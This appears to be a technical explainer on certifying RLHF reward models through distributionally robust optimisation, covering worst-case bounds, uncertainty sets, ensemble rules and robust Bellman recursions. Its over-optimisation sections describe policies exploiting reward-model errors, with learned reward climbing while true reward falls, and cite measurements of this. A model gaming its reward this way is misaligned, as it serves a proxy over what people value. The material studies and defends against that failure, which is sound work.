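# Certifying learned reward models through distributionally robust optimisation

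## Learned reward models and what a certificate must say

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the learned reward, written r̂. It stands in for the true reward r*, which is how much the people concerned would actually value the answer and cannot be observed. The learned reward is wrong for some answers, and training tends to favour answers whose scores are too high.

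Distributionally robust optimisation is a mathematical approach to making decisions when probabilities are poorly known. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, trace it to Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock without knowing the distribution of demand. The decision-maker specifies a set of possibilities instead of one best estimate, then chooses the decision with the best worst-case outcome over that set. For RLHF, the set contains reward functions near r̂. The result is a certificate, which consists of a proved lower bound on the trained model's performance under the true reward and the condition under which that bound holds.

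### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

It is often much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out in their survey of the field. To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses y1 and y2,

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

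The running example is one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, whose learned rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The formula predicts that an annotator prefers A to B 55% of the time and A to C 69% of the time. Equal rewards would give 50%.

Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. This is logistic regression on reward differences.

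The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted choice the same, so comparison data cannot reveal the constant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy under the usual training objective.

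That does no harm in training, but it causes problems for certificates. The statement "the true value is at least 0.6" is meaningless until we fix the zero point. Distances between r̂ and r* have the same problem, because a perfect reward model with 5 added to every score appears to be wrong by 5 everywhere. A common fix is to set the untrained policy's average reward to zero, so that every value measures the gain over that policy. In the running example, we assume that r̂ and r* have the same zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its downstream effects, and not treating the raw score as an absolute utility.

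### Training a policy against the scores

The language model under training is the policy, π, a rule that gives each response y to a prompt x its probability π(y|x). Training normally starts from a model that has already learned to imitate human demonstrations, and this starting model serves as the reference policy, π0. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

The first term is the average learned reward of the policy's responses. The second penalises the policy π for drifting from π0. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is included because the reward model was trained almost entirely on responses much like those of π0. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

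The exact solution to this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r̂(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose π0 picks A, B and C with equal probability. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives them 53%, 36% and 11%. At β = 0.1, it gives A 88%, B 12% and C almost nothing. As β goes to zero, it approaches the greedy policy, which always answers A.

Real response sets are far too large for the rescaling step, so developers approximate the solution by reinforcement learning. In early large systems, they mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of high-scoring samples in small steps. A cruder alternative, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses from the unchanged policy and returns the highest-scoring one.

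In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, so a learned reward is not always needed. Liu and colleagues regard such verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because a checker captures only a narrow notion of quality and does not measure helpfulness, tone or safety. Where a learned reward is still needed, they attribute the difficulty to selection. A reward model that is accurate on average over its data can still mislead, because the error that matters is on the responses that optimisation selects, and optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high.

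### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model, using PPO and best-of-n, and tracked both the smaller model's score and the gold score.

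The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, then peaked and fell. The stretch after the peak, where the learned reward still climbs while the true reward drops, is over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, which peaks at d = a/(2b);
- d(a − b·log d) for PPO, which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

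The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and their curves declined more gently. Reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy. The widely used KL penalty stopped training earlier along the same curve but did not raise the curve, though the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

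One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, at 0.90 and −0.34. (The best of 30,000, about a pothole, got 0.95 and 0.55. Single prompts are noisy, and the clean curve appears only in averages.)

The fall must come from a systematic error, because random noise in the scores cannot explain it. If the learned reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it would still raise the gold reward, though by less than the learned reward rose. Gao and colleagues suspected mainly that the policy moves to responses unlike the reward model's training data, where patterns from that data no longer hold. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the data but stop being better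 at lengths well beyond those it contains.

The gold model is itself a stand-in, and the experiment leaves out any gap between an annotator's label and what the annotator wants, so the decline it measured is only part of the problem. The pattern has reappeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts replacing the gold score. Gold models are still commonly used for evaluation. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) use one to evaluate their own training method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

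Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K). The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in their model, where rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, the data carry no information about any other response. The gain therefore cannot exceed what the best of about 2M draws would give, which grows roughly as √(log M). Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about a tenth.

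Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%. The evidence that peak gold reward grows very slowly is therefore much firmer than the evidence for the square root, although tests on the larger reward models favoured the square root. The advice for setting a KL limit is to let it grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

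### Expected reward as an inner product

Agents that act over many steps need a more general description, and much of the theory of robust rewards uses it. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a) for each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the occupancy measure of a policy as

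η^π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

which is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected total reward, J_r(π), is then the sum of η^π(s, a)·r(s, a) over all pairs. In other words it is the inner product ⟨η^π, r⟩.

The true value of a policy differs from its learned value by exactly ⟨η^π, r* − r̂⟩, so each reward error is weighted by how often the policy visits the state-action pair where it occurs. With γ = 0.9, a policy that repeats one action in one state forever has an occupancy of 10 at that pair, and a score that is 0.1 too high there overstates the policy's value by 1.0. A far larger error in a state that the policy never visits does not affect the difference.

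The geometry also explains over-optimisation. The achievable occupancy measures of a finite process form a polytope, a flat-faced solid whose corners belong to policies that never randomise. Maximising a reward means moving as far as possible in that reward's direction, and strong optimisation ends at a corner. If r̂ and r* point in slightly different directions, optimising r̂ can raise both rewards at first and then lower r* on the way to the corner. Karwowski and colleagues drew random pairs of true and learned rewards in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Over-optimisation is therefore common but not inevitable. It depends on r*, so nobody can tell from r̂ alone whether it will occur in a particular training run.

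A language model answering a prompt is the one-step case. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after that action. For a fixed prompt, the occupancy of a response is its probability. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the possible responses to a prompt as a very large but finite list. They represent the policy and the reward as vectors over this list, so the expected reward is their inner product. In the running example r̂ = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), the greedy policy is (1, 0, 0), and its learned value is 1.0.

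### The form of a certificate

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the word certificate for a number, computed from data, that bounds the true expected cost of a decision from above with a stated probability. For rewards the bound comes from below. Let U be the uncertainty set, a collection of reward functions around r̂ whose size is the radius δ. Every robust certificate for a policy π then has the same form:

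If r* lies in U, then J_{r*}(π) ≥ V, where V is the lowest value of J_r(π) over all r in U.

The proof is that the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value at any member, and r* is a member of U by assumption. Finding V may take hard mathematics, but once someone has computed it correctly, only the assumption is open to dispute. That assumption is a claim about annotators, their preferences and a trained network, so it needs evidence from outside the calculation.

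In the setting that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn study, theory can supply much of that evidence. Their data are independent samples from the distribution they want to learn about, and if its tails are thin enough, a theorem gives a radius at which the set contains that distribution with, say, 95% probability. But they find this radius too cautious in practice and recommend calibrating it by resampling the data. RLHF is harder because r* is never observed directly, only choices between responses, and training then moves the policy to responses that the data may not cover. A comparable theorem would need further assumptions about how reward errors behave.

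A certificate can therefore be unsatisfactory in two ways. If U is large, the condition is easy to believe, but the bound V may be so low that π0 would have met it without training. A small U gives a higher bound but makes the condition doubtful. If the condition fails, the certificate no longer applies, though the policy may still do well.

The greedy policy earns 1.0 if the learned rewards are right. If A's score is 0.4 too high and the others are right, it earns 0.6, whereas answering B would have earned 0.8. The corresponding certificate guarantees that the greedy policy's true value is at least 0.6 if A's score is at most 0.4 too high. Errors in the scores of B and C do not affect this bound, because the policy never gives those answers.

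The condition is hard to verify. Lowering A's reward from 1.0 to 0.6 changes its lead over B from +0.2 to −0.2, so annotators would choose A 45% of the time where the reward model predicts 55%. Telling those two rates apart, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 270 independent comparisons of A with B. Aouad and colleagues used each response in only one comparison, even though their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons. A reward model fitted to data like that gets A's score largely by generalising from other responses, and the 0.4 has to cover the largest error that this generalisation could produce.

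## Sets of possible rewards and the worst case over them

The certificate for the greedy policy allowed for a single error, a score for A that is up to 0.4 too high. Errors can fall on any response, though, and a developer who wants a good certificate has to compare many policies, each with its own worst case. Distributionally robust optimisation treats this comparison as a game. The developer picks a policy π. An imaginary adversary, who knows π, then picks a distribution P over reward functions from the uncertainty set U, aiming to make the expected reward as low as possible. The developer therefore solves

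max over π of [ min over P in U of E_{R∼P} ⟨π, R⟩ ].

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the adversary's part of the problem "nature's subproblem". The adversary is a device for computing a minimum, and using it does not require assuming that annotators or reward models are hostile.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in a review also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the game's equilibrium, a policy and a distribution such that neither player would change their choice after seeing the other's. An equilibrium gives a quick test of optimality. If a policy has worst-case value V, and U contains a reward under which no policy earns more than V, then no policy can have a better worst case.

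Robust optimisation, an older method, uses no probabilities and guards against every parameter value in a set. Kuhn and colleagues explain that researchers moved to sets of distributions partly because guarding equally against every value can be too cautious. For rewards, switching to sets of distributions often makes no difference, as the Wasserstein ball below illustrates.

### Four kinds of set

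For one prompt with n possible responses, a reward function is a vector of n numbers. Four kinds of uncertainty set are common.

- A norm ball contains every reward vector r with ‖r − r̂‖ ≤ δ. The l1 norm adds up the absolute errors over all responses, the l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest single error.
- A finite set contains K reward vectors. They usually come from an ensemble, which is a group of reward models that a developer trains separately for the same task.
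- A Wasserstein ball contains distributions over reward vectors. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand. If moving a unit of sand costs the distance it travels, the Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of reshaping one pile into the other. The ball contains every distribution within δ of a central distribution P0.
- A KL ball contains every distribution Q with KL(Q ‖ P0) ≤ δ.

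A distribution Q in a KL ball can give probability only to reward vectors that already have some under P0. If P0 puts all its probability on one learned reward, the KL ball contains only P0, however large δ is. A Wasserstein ball around the same P0 also contains distributions that give probability to rewards no trained model has produced.

The worst case over a set of rewards stays the same if we add every weighted average of its members. Expected reward is linear in r, so a policy's value under a weighted average of rewards cannot be lower than its lowest value under the individual rewards. A guarantee over an ensemble therefore also covers every weighted average of its members.

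Assumptions that look different can give the same certificate. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) describes a set in which at most Γ parameters are wrong, each by a limited amount. With Γ = 1 and a limit of 0.4, the weighted averages of such errors fill exactly the l1 ball of radius 0.4. So a developer who assumes that one unknown score is off by up to 0.4 gets the same certificate as one who assumes that the sizes of all the errors add up to at most 0.4.

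### Why a Wasserstein ball reduces to a norm ball

Wang and colleagues start from a distribution over reward functions because people disagree. Each user has their own reward function, and r* is the mean over the population of users. For each prompt, the uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of radius δ around the distribution that puts all its probability on r̂, with the distance between reward vectors measured in an lp norm. The set contains infinitely many distributions, but the adversary's problem reduces to choosing one vector.

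1. Expected reward is linear. Averaging ⟨π, R⟩ over P gives ⟨π, r̄⟩, where r̄ is the mean of R under P. Two distributions with the same mean give every policy the same value, so only the set of possible means matters.

2. No distribution in the ball has a mean further than δ from r̂. All the sand in the central pile sits at r̂, so the cost of reshaping it into P is the average distance E‖R − r̂‖. By Jensen's inequality, the length of an average is at most the average length, and hence ‖r̄ − r̂‖ ≤ E‖R − r̂‖ ≤ δ.

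3. Every vector within δ of r̂ is the mean of some distribution in the ball. Given such a vector s, take the distribution that puts all its probability on s. Moving the whole pile from r̂ to s costs ‖s − r̂‖, which is at most δ.

The possible means are therefore exactly the vectors s with ‖s − r̂‖ ≤ δ. The same is true for Wasserstein distances that average the q-th power of the distance and then take the q-th root, for any q ≥ 1, because this root is never smaller than the plain average distance.

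The reduction makes the calculation much easier, but it limits what the certificate covers. If half the users value a response at 2 and half at 0, the response counts the same in the certificate as one that everyone values at 1, so a policy can meet its guarantee while serving a large minority badly.

Wang and colleagues also prove the result for a central distribution that is spread out. Shifting every possible reward by the same vector moves the mean by that vector and the distribution by a Wasserstein distance equal to the vector's length, so the possible means form a ball around the central distribution's mean. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball around an ensemble therefore doesn't depend on how much the members disagree. Ten reward models that all score a response 0.6 give the same worst case as eight that score it 1 and two that score it −1.

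### The dual-norm formula

The adversary now has to choose an error vector Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ that makes ⟨π, r̂ + Δ⟩ as small as possible. This splits into ⟨π, r̂⟩, which the adversary cannot change, and ⟨π, Δ⟩. Every norm has a dual norm, written ‖·‖\*, and ‖π‖\* is defined as the largest value of ⟨π, Δ⟩ over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1. Scaling Δ by δ and reversing its sign gives the lowest possible value, −δ‖π‖\*. Hence

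worst-case value of π = ⟨π, r̂⟩ − δ · ‖π‖\*.

We can find the dual of the l1 norm by hand. The loss from an error vector is at most the sum of π(y)·|Δ(y)| over all responses. Since the |Δ(y)| sum to at most δ, the loss is at most δ times the largest probability in π. The adversary achieves this loss by lowering the score of the most probable response by the full δ. The dual of l1 is therefore the l∞ norm, which is the largest absolute entry. The dual of l∞ is l1, and l2 is its own dual.

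The formula is a case of a more general result. Bertsimas and colleagues report that when the coefficients of a linear constraint range over a norm ball, the robust constraint contains a penalty in the dual norm. The robust problem is still a linear program for l1 and l∞ balls, but becomes a second-order cone program for an l2 ball. Second-order cone programs are slightly harder to solve, though fast methods exist for both types.

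In the running example, r̂ = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), and we take δ = 0.4. With the l1 ball, a policy's worst-case value is its learned value minus 0.4 times its largest probability. The greedy policy gets 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Splitting evenly between A and B gives a learned value of 0.9 and a largest probability of 0.5, so the worst case is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Suppose the adversary lowers the reward for A by 0.3 and the reward for B by 0.1, which uses its full budget of 0.4. The rewards become (0.7, 0.7, 0.2), so no policy can earn more than 0.7. By the equilibrium test, (0.5, 0.5, 0) is optimal.

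The choice of norm changes the answer considerably, as the worst-case values at δ = 0.4 show:

| Norm of the ball | Penalty | Greedy (1, 0, 0) | Even split (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Uniform | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.4 × largest probability | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.53 | (0.5, 0.5, 0), 0.70 |
| l2 | 0.4 × Euclidean length of π | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 | about (0.69, 0.31, 0), 0.64 |
| l∞ | 0.4 for every policy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.27 | (1, 0, 0), 0.60 |

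The l∞ ball allows every score to be wrong by 0.4 at once. Because a policy's probabilities add up to one, every policy has the same penalty, so randomising gives no protection and the best policy is still the greedy one that ordinary training aims for. The l∞ certificate therefore gives a developer the worst-case reward but doesn't help in choosing a policy. Under the l1 ball, spreading probability across responses does reduce the penalty, because the adversary has to divide a fixed total error among them.

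As δ grows, the l1 solution spreads probability over more responses. The greedy policy is best when δ is below 0.2, the even split between A and B from 0.2 to 1.4, and the uniform policy above 1.4. Kuhn and colleagues cite a similar result from investment, by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), that dividing money equally among all the assets is best when the Wasserstein ball around estimated asset returns becomes very large. The even split in our example also ignores that r̂ scores A above B. Wang and colleagues object to this behaviour, which arises because the l1 penalty depends only on the largest probability, whichever response has it. They propose minimising regret instead of maximising worst-case value.

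### Zero points and very large response sets

The value 0.7 depends on the assumption that r̂ and r* have the same zero point. A guarantee on the gain over the reference policy does not, since a constant added to every reward cancels out. The gain is ⟨π − π0, r⟩, and the same derivation gives its lowest value over the ball:

⟨π − π0, r̂⟩ − δ · ‖π − π0‖\*.

With the uniform π0 and the l1 ball, the even split between A and B has a learned gain of 0.233. The largest entry of π − π0 in absolute value is 1/3, for response C. The guaranteed gain is therefore 0.233 − 0.133 = 0.10, compared with 0.07 for the greedy policy. The adversary's best move against the even split is now to raise C's score, because π0 sometimes gives C and π never does. The guaranteed gain is much smaller than 0.7, but it shows whether training helped, which a developer is more likely to want to know.

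The l1 ball raises another difficulty when the response set is large, because it limits the sum of the errors over all possible responses. A total of 0.4 is a reasonable allowance for three responses, but only an almost perfect reward model would stay within it over the vast number of responses a language model can produce. Wang and colleagues therefore let δ grow with the number of responses, then scale it down to the group of 16 responses that their algorithm samples for each prompt.

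They also give a version of the formula that avoids the problem by weighting errors. Let μ(y) be the probability of response y in the reward model's training data, and suppose the average error under μ is at most ε:

Σ μ(y) · |r(y) − r̂(y)| ≤ ε.

Writing π(y) as μ(y) times the ratio π(y)/μ(y) shows that the loss is at most ε times the largest ratio. For a single prompt, the worst-case value is

⟨π, r̂⟩ − ε · max over y of π(y)/μ(y).

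The largest ratio is the coverage coefficient. In the example, take μ to be uniform and ε = 0.4/3. The greedy policy gives A three times as often as the data do, so its penalty is 3ε = 0.4, as before. If over-optimisation makes some response a thousand times more likely than it was in the data, the certificate has to multiply the average error by a thousand.

### Charging the adversary for reweighting

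A KL ball is of no use with a single learned reward. It needs a reward model that gives each response a distribution of possible scores, p. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from such a distribution. Instead of confining the adversary to a ball, they charge a price for moving away from p. For each response separately, the adversary chooses a distribution Q to minimise

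E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

Training uses the minimum, called the effective reward r̃, in place of the ordinary score. A large β penalises reweighting heavily, which keeps Q close to p, and lowering β lets the adversary put more weight on the lowest scores.

To find the minimum, define Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and the tilted distribution Q\*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/Z, which moves probability towards low scores. For any Q,

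log(Q/p) = log(Q/Q\*) + log(Q\*/p) = log(Q/Q\*) − r/β − log Z.

Averaging over Q and multiplying by β gives β·KL(Q ‖ p) = β·KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − E_Q[r] − β log Z. Adding E_Q[r] to both sides turns the adversary's objective into

−β log Z + β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore chooses Q = Q\*, and the effective reward is

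r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

In finance this quantity is known as the entropic risk measure. It never exceeds the mean score, and it equals the mean only if p has no spread. The algebra is the same as for the KL-penalised training objective, whose solution tilts π0 towards high rewards. (The KL penalty on the policy is itself a form of protection against reward error.)

The effective reward is easily mistaken for a lower bound on the true reward. Suppose an ensemble has ten members, and for some response eight give a score of 1 and two give −1. Treating the members as equally likely, p puts 80% on 1 and 20% on −1. At β = 1,

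r̃ = −log(0.8·e^(−1) + 0.2·e) ≈ 0.18.

The adversary has raised the weight of the two low scores from 20% to about 65%. The mean score under this tilted distribution, Q\*, is −0.30, which is what the response would be worth if Q\* were the true distribution. The effective reward is 0.47 higher because it includes the adversary's penalty for reweighting, which no user receives.

The derivation yields a certificate only if the developer chooses a radius δ as well as computing r̃. For every Q and every β, E_Q[r] ≥ r̃ − β·KL(Q ‖ p), so if the true distribution lies within a KL divergence δ of p, the mean reward is at least r̃ − βδ. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which applies the formula to uncertainty about how an environment behaves, proves that the best of these bounds over all β equals the exact worst case over the KL ball. The penalised problem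 and the ball therefore contain the same information.

### Ensemble rules as special cases

Before this formula reached RLHF, developers used simpler rules to combine an ensemble's scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three, which score each response by the members' mean score, their lowest score, or their mean minus λ times their variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the effective reward.

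As β goes to infinity, −β log((1/K)·Σ exp(−r_i/β)) tends to the mean of the scores, because the penalty on reweighting keeps the weights close to uniform. As β goes to zero, it tends to the minimum, because the term with the lowest score becomes much larger than the rest of the sum.

The variance rule comes from expanding the effective reward in powers of 1/β:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is now the mean of p, σ² is its variance and κ₃ measures its asymmetry. Stopping after the variance gives the third rule with λ = 1/(2β). If p is a bell curve, all the later terms are zero and the rule is exact.

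An ensemble with two dissenters is far from a bell curve. Its mean is 0.6, and its variance is 0.64.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 10 the two agree. At β = 1 the variance rule is not conservative enough, because it leaves out the long tail on the low side. At β = 0.1 it returns −2.6, which no reweighting of the ten members could produce, since none of them scored the response below −1. (Hahami and colleagues divide by nine instead of ten when they estimate the variance, which makes the result about −3.0.) The expansion fails here because, for this ensemble, the series converges only when β is above about 0.58. At β = 0.1 the first omitted term is −12.8.

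Hahami and colleagues plot the same failure for an ensemble of this shape, yet they recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. They argue that with five members, the variance estimate already has a relative error of about 71%, and estimates of the later terms are worse. That is a fair argument against adding more terms to the series, but the rule could still include a simple safeguard, such as never going below the lowest member's score.

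They also use one β for the policy's KL penalty and for the adversary, which removes the need to tune λ, though they say that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal. Results from Coste and colleagues suggest using separate values. In their best-of-n sampling, λ = 0.5 worked best, which corresponds to β = 1 for the adversary, but the best KL penalty in most of their PPO runs was 0.01. Using 0.01 for both would set λ to 50, and even slight disagreement among the members would then outweigh their mean score.

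### Ensembles in practice

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models, and in some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-n sampling, the minimum and variance rules prevented over-optimisation, but the mean did not when labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it, compared with the average single reward model. In PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

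A more recent comparison is less favourable to ensembles. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and measured the peak improvement in gold reward. An ensemble with the mean rule reached 0.94 and one with the variance rule 1.00, against 1.20 for plain PPO with one reward model. The comparison is not quite even, because the ensembles consisted of five small models of different types and the single reward model came from a different pretrained model. It still shows that an ensemble can do worse than one good reward model.

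One difficulty is how to obtain p. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, compared methods of attaching uncertainty to a reward model's scores and found that none was best in every case. They deliberately left out policy training, so their results do not settle which method would best prevent over-optimisation. Ensembles also take extra memory and computing time, so Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from within a single reward model. A KL ball can only reweight the members' scores, so none of the three rules can correct an error that all the members share.

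The minimum rule has its own certificate. Coste and colleagues observe that it protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. This can be a different member for each response. If, for each response, some member's score is no higher than the true reward, then the lowest score is no higher either, so the policy's average lowest score is a lower bound on its true value.

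That bound can be much lower than the worst case over the ensemble as a finite set. Suppose one reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.4, and another scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.0. A policy that gives A and B equally often averages 0.7 under either model, so 0.7 is its worst case over the two. The minimum rule scores both responses at 0.4 and so guarantees only 0.4. To claim 0.7, the developer has to assume that one of the two models, or some weighted average of them, is right about both A and B. The 0.4 guarantee also covers the case in which each model is wrong about the response it scores higher.

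## Rectangularity and the independence of reward errors across states

The ensemble's two guarantees, 0.7 and 0.4, differ because the minimum rule lets the adversary take A's score from one model and B's from the other. The same issue arises when an agent moves through many states or a language model answers many prompts. If the adversary can choose each state's errors separately, the worst case is easy to compute but may be far too pessimistic.

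### Three kinds of reward set

Let U be a set of reward functions r(s, a) over a finite number of states and actions.

- U is (s,a)-rectangular if each state-action pair has its own range of possible rewards and U contains every combination of them. An example is the set with |r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ δ for every pair.
- U is s-rectangular if each state has its own set of possible reward vectors, with one entry per action, and U contains every combination of these vectors. The actions in one state may share an error budget, as in ‖r(s, ·) − r̂(s, ·)‖₂ ≤ δ for every s, but an error in one state places no limit on the errors in another.
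- U is coupled if errors in different states do limit each other. The usual example is a single ball around the whole table of rewards, ‖r − r̂‖₂ ≤ δ, where a large error in one state leaves less for the rest.

Rectangularity gets its name from the fact that two numbers with separate ranges fill a rectangle in the plane. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. An l∞ ball around the whole reward table is (s,a)-rectangular because it limits each error separately.

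Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, gives a test for s-rectangularity. Take any two members of the set and build a third by copying some states from the first and the remaining states from the second. The set is s-rectangular if and only if the result always belongs to it. (The notes state this for transition probabilities, but it works equally well for rewards.)

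### The robust Bellman recursion

The standard way to evaluate a policy over many steps is the Bellman recursion. The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Starting from any guess and updating every state repeatedly, we get the true values, because each pass shrinks the largest error at least by the factor γ. The robust version adds a minimum over rewards:

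v(s) = min over r in U of Σ_a π(a|s) · [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) · v(s′)].

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed recursions of this kind for (s,a)-rectangular sets of transition probabilities. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) extended the approach to s-rectangular sets.

The recursion minimises over rewards separately in each state. If U is s-rectangular, combining the minimising rewards from all the states gives a single reward function in U. That function gives the policy its lowest value from every starting state, so the recursion computes the worst case exactly.

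Grand-Clément makes the argument precise by treating the adversary as an agent in its own decision process. The states are the same, the adversary's actions in state s are the possibilities that the set allows there, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. A deterministic policy for the adversary is one choice per state, which is exactly a member of an s-rectangular set. The ordinary theory and algorithms of Markov decision processes therefore apply to the adversary.

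The recursion still converges on a coupled set U, so the user gets no warning that the answer is wrong. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that the recursion returns the value for the smallest s-rectangular set containing U. The update in state s uses only the rewards in s, and the possible rewards in s are the same for both sets. Both sets therefore give the same update in every state and the same final values.

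The answer is still a valid lower bound, because the larger set contains U. But when a developer runs the recursion on a coupled set, the certified value may be much lower than the actual worst case over U.

### Coupled transition probabilities

Most research on robust decision processes concerns uncertain transition probabilities, and for these, coupling makes the problem hard. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones. (An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge class of scheduling, routing and puzzle problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.)

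Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some route through a network visits every node exactly once and returns to its start.

1. Each of the N nodes becomes a state with a single action, so the policy has nothing to choose. Moves are possible only along the network's links.
2. The adversary picks the transition probabilities. The probabilities of leaving each state add up to one, as always, but the set also requires the probabilities of entering each state to add up to one. This second condition couples the states.
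3. The agent begins in a state that pays 1, and all the others pay 0. The adversary therefore wants to delay the agent's return.
4. The condition on entering keeps the average return time at or below N steps, so the worst-case value cannot be less than 1/(1 − γ^N). The adversary reaches this bound exactly when the network has a tour of all N nodes.

For ten nodes and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 1.535. Anyone who could compute the worst-case value could tell whether the tour exists by comparing that value with the bound. Even evaluating a fixed policy is therefore hard, although the set is a convex polytope.

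Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) conclude that, without assumptions about the rewards, s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the only tractable ones. The 2026 notes state that the dynamic programming recursion is correct for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set's convex hull is s-rectangular. A convex compact set must also be s-rectangular for a single policy always to be optimal from every starting distribution.

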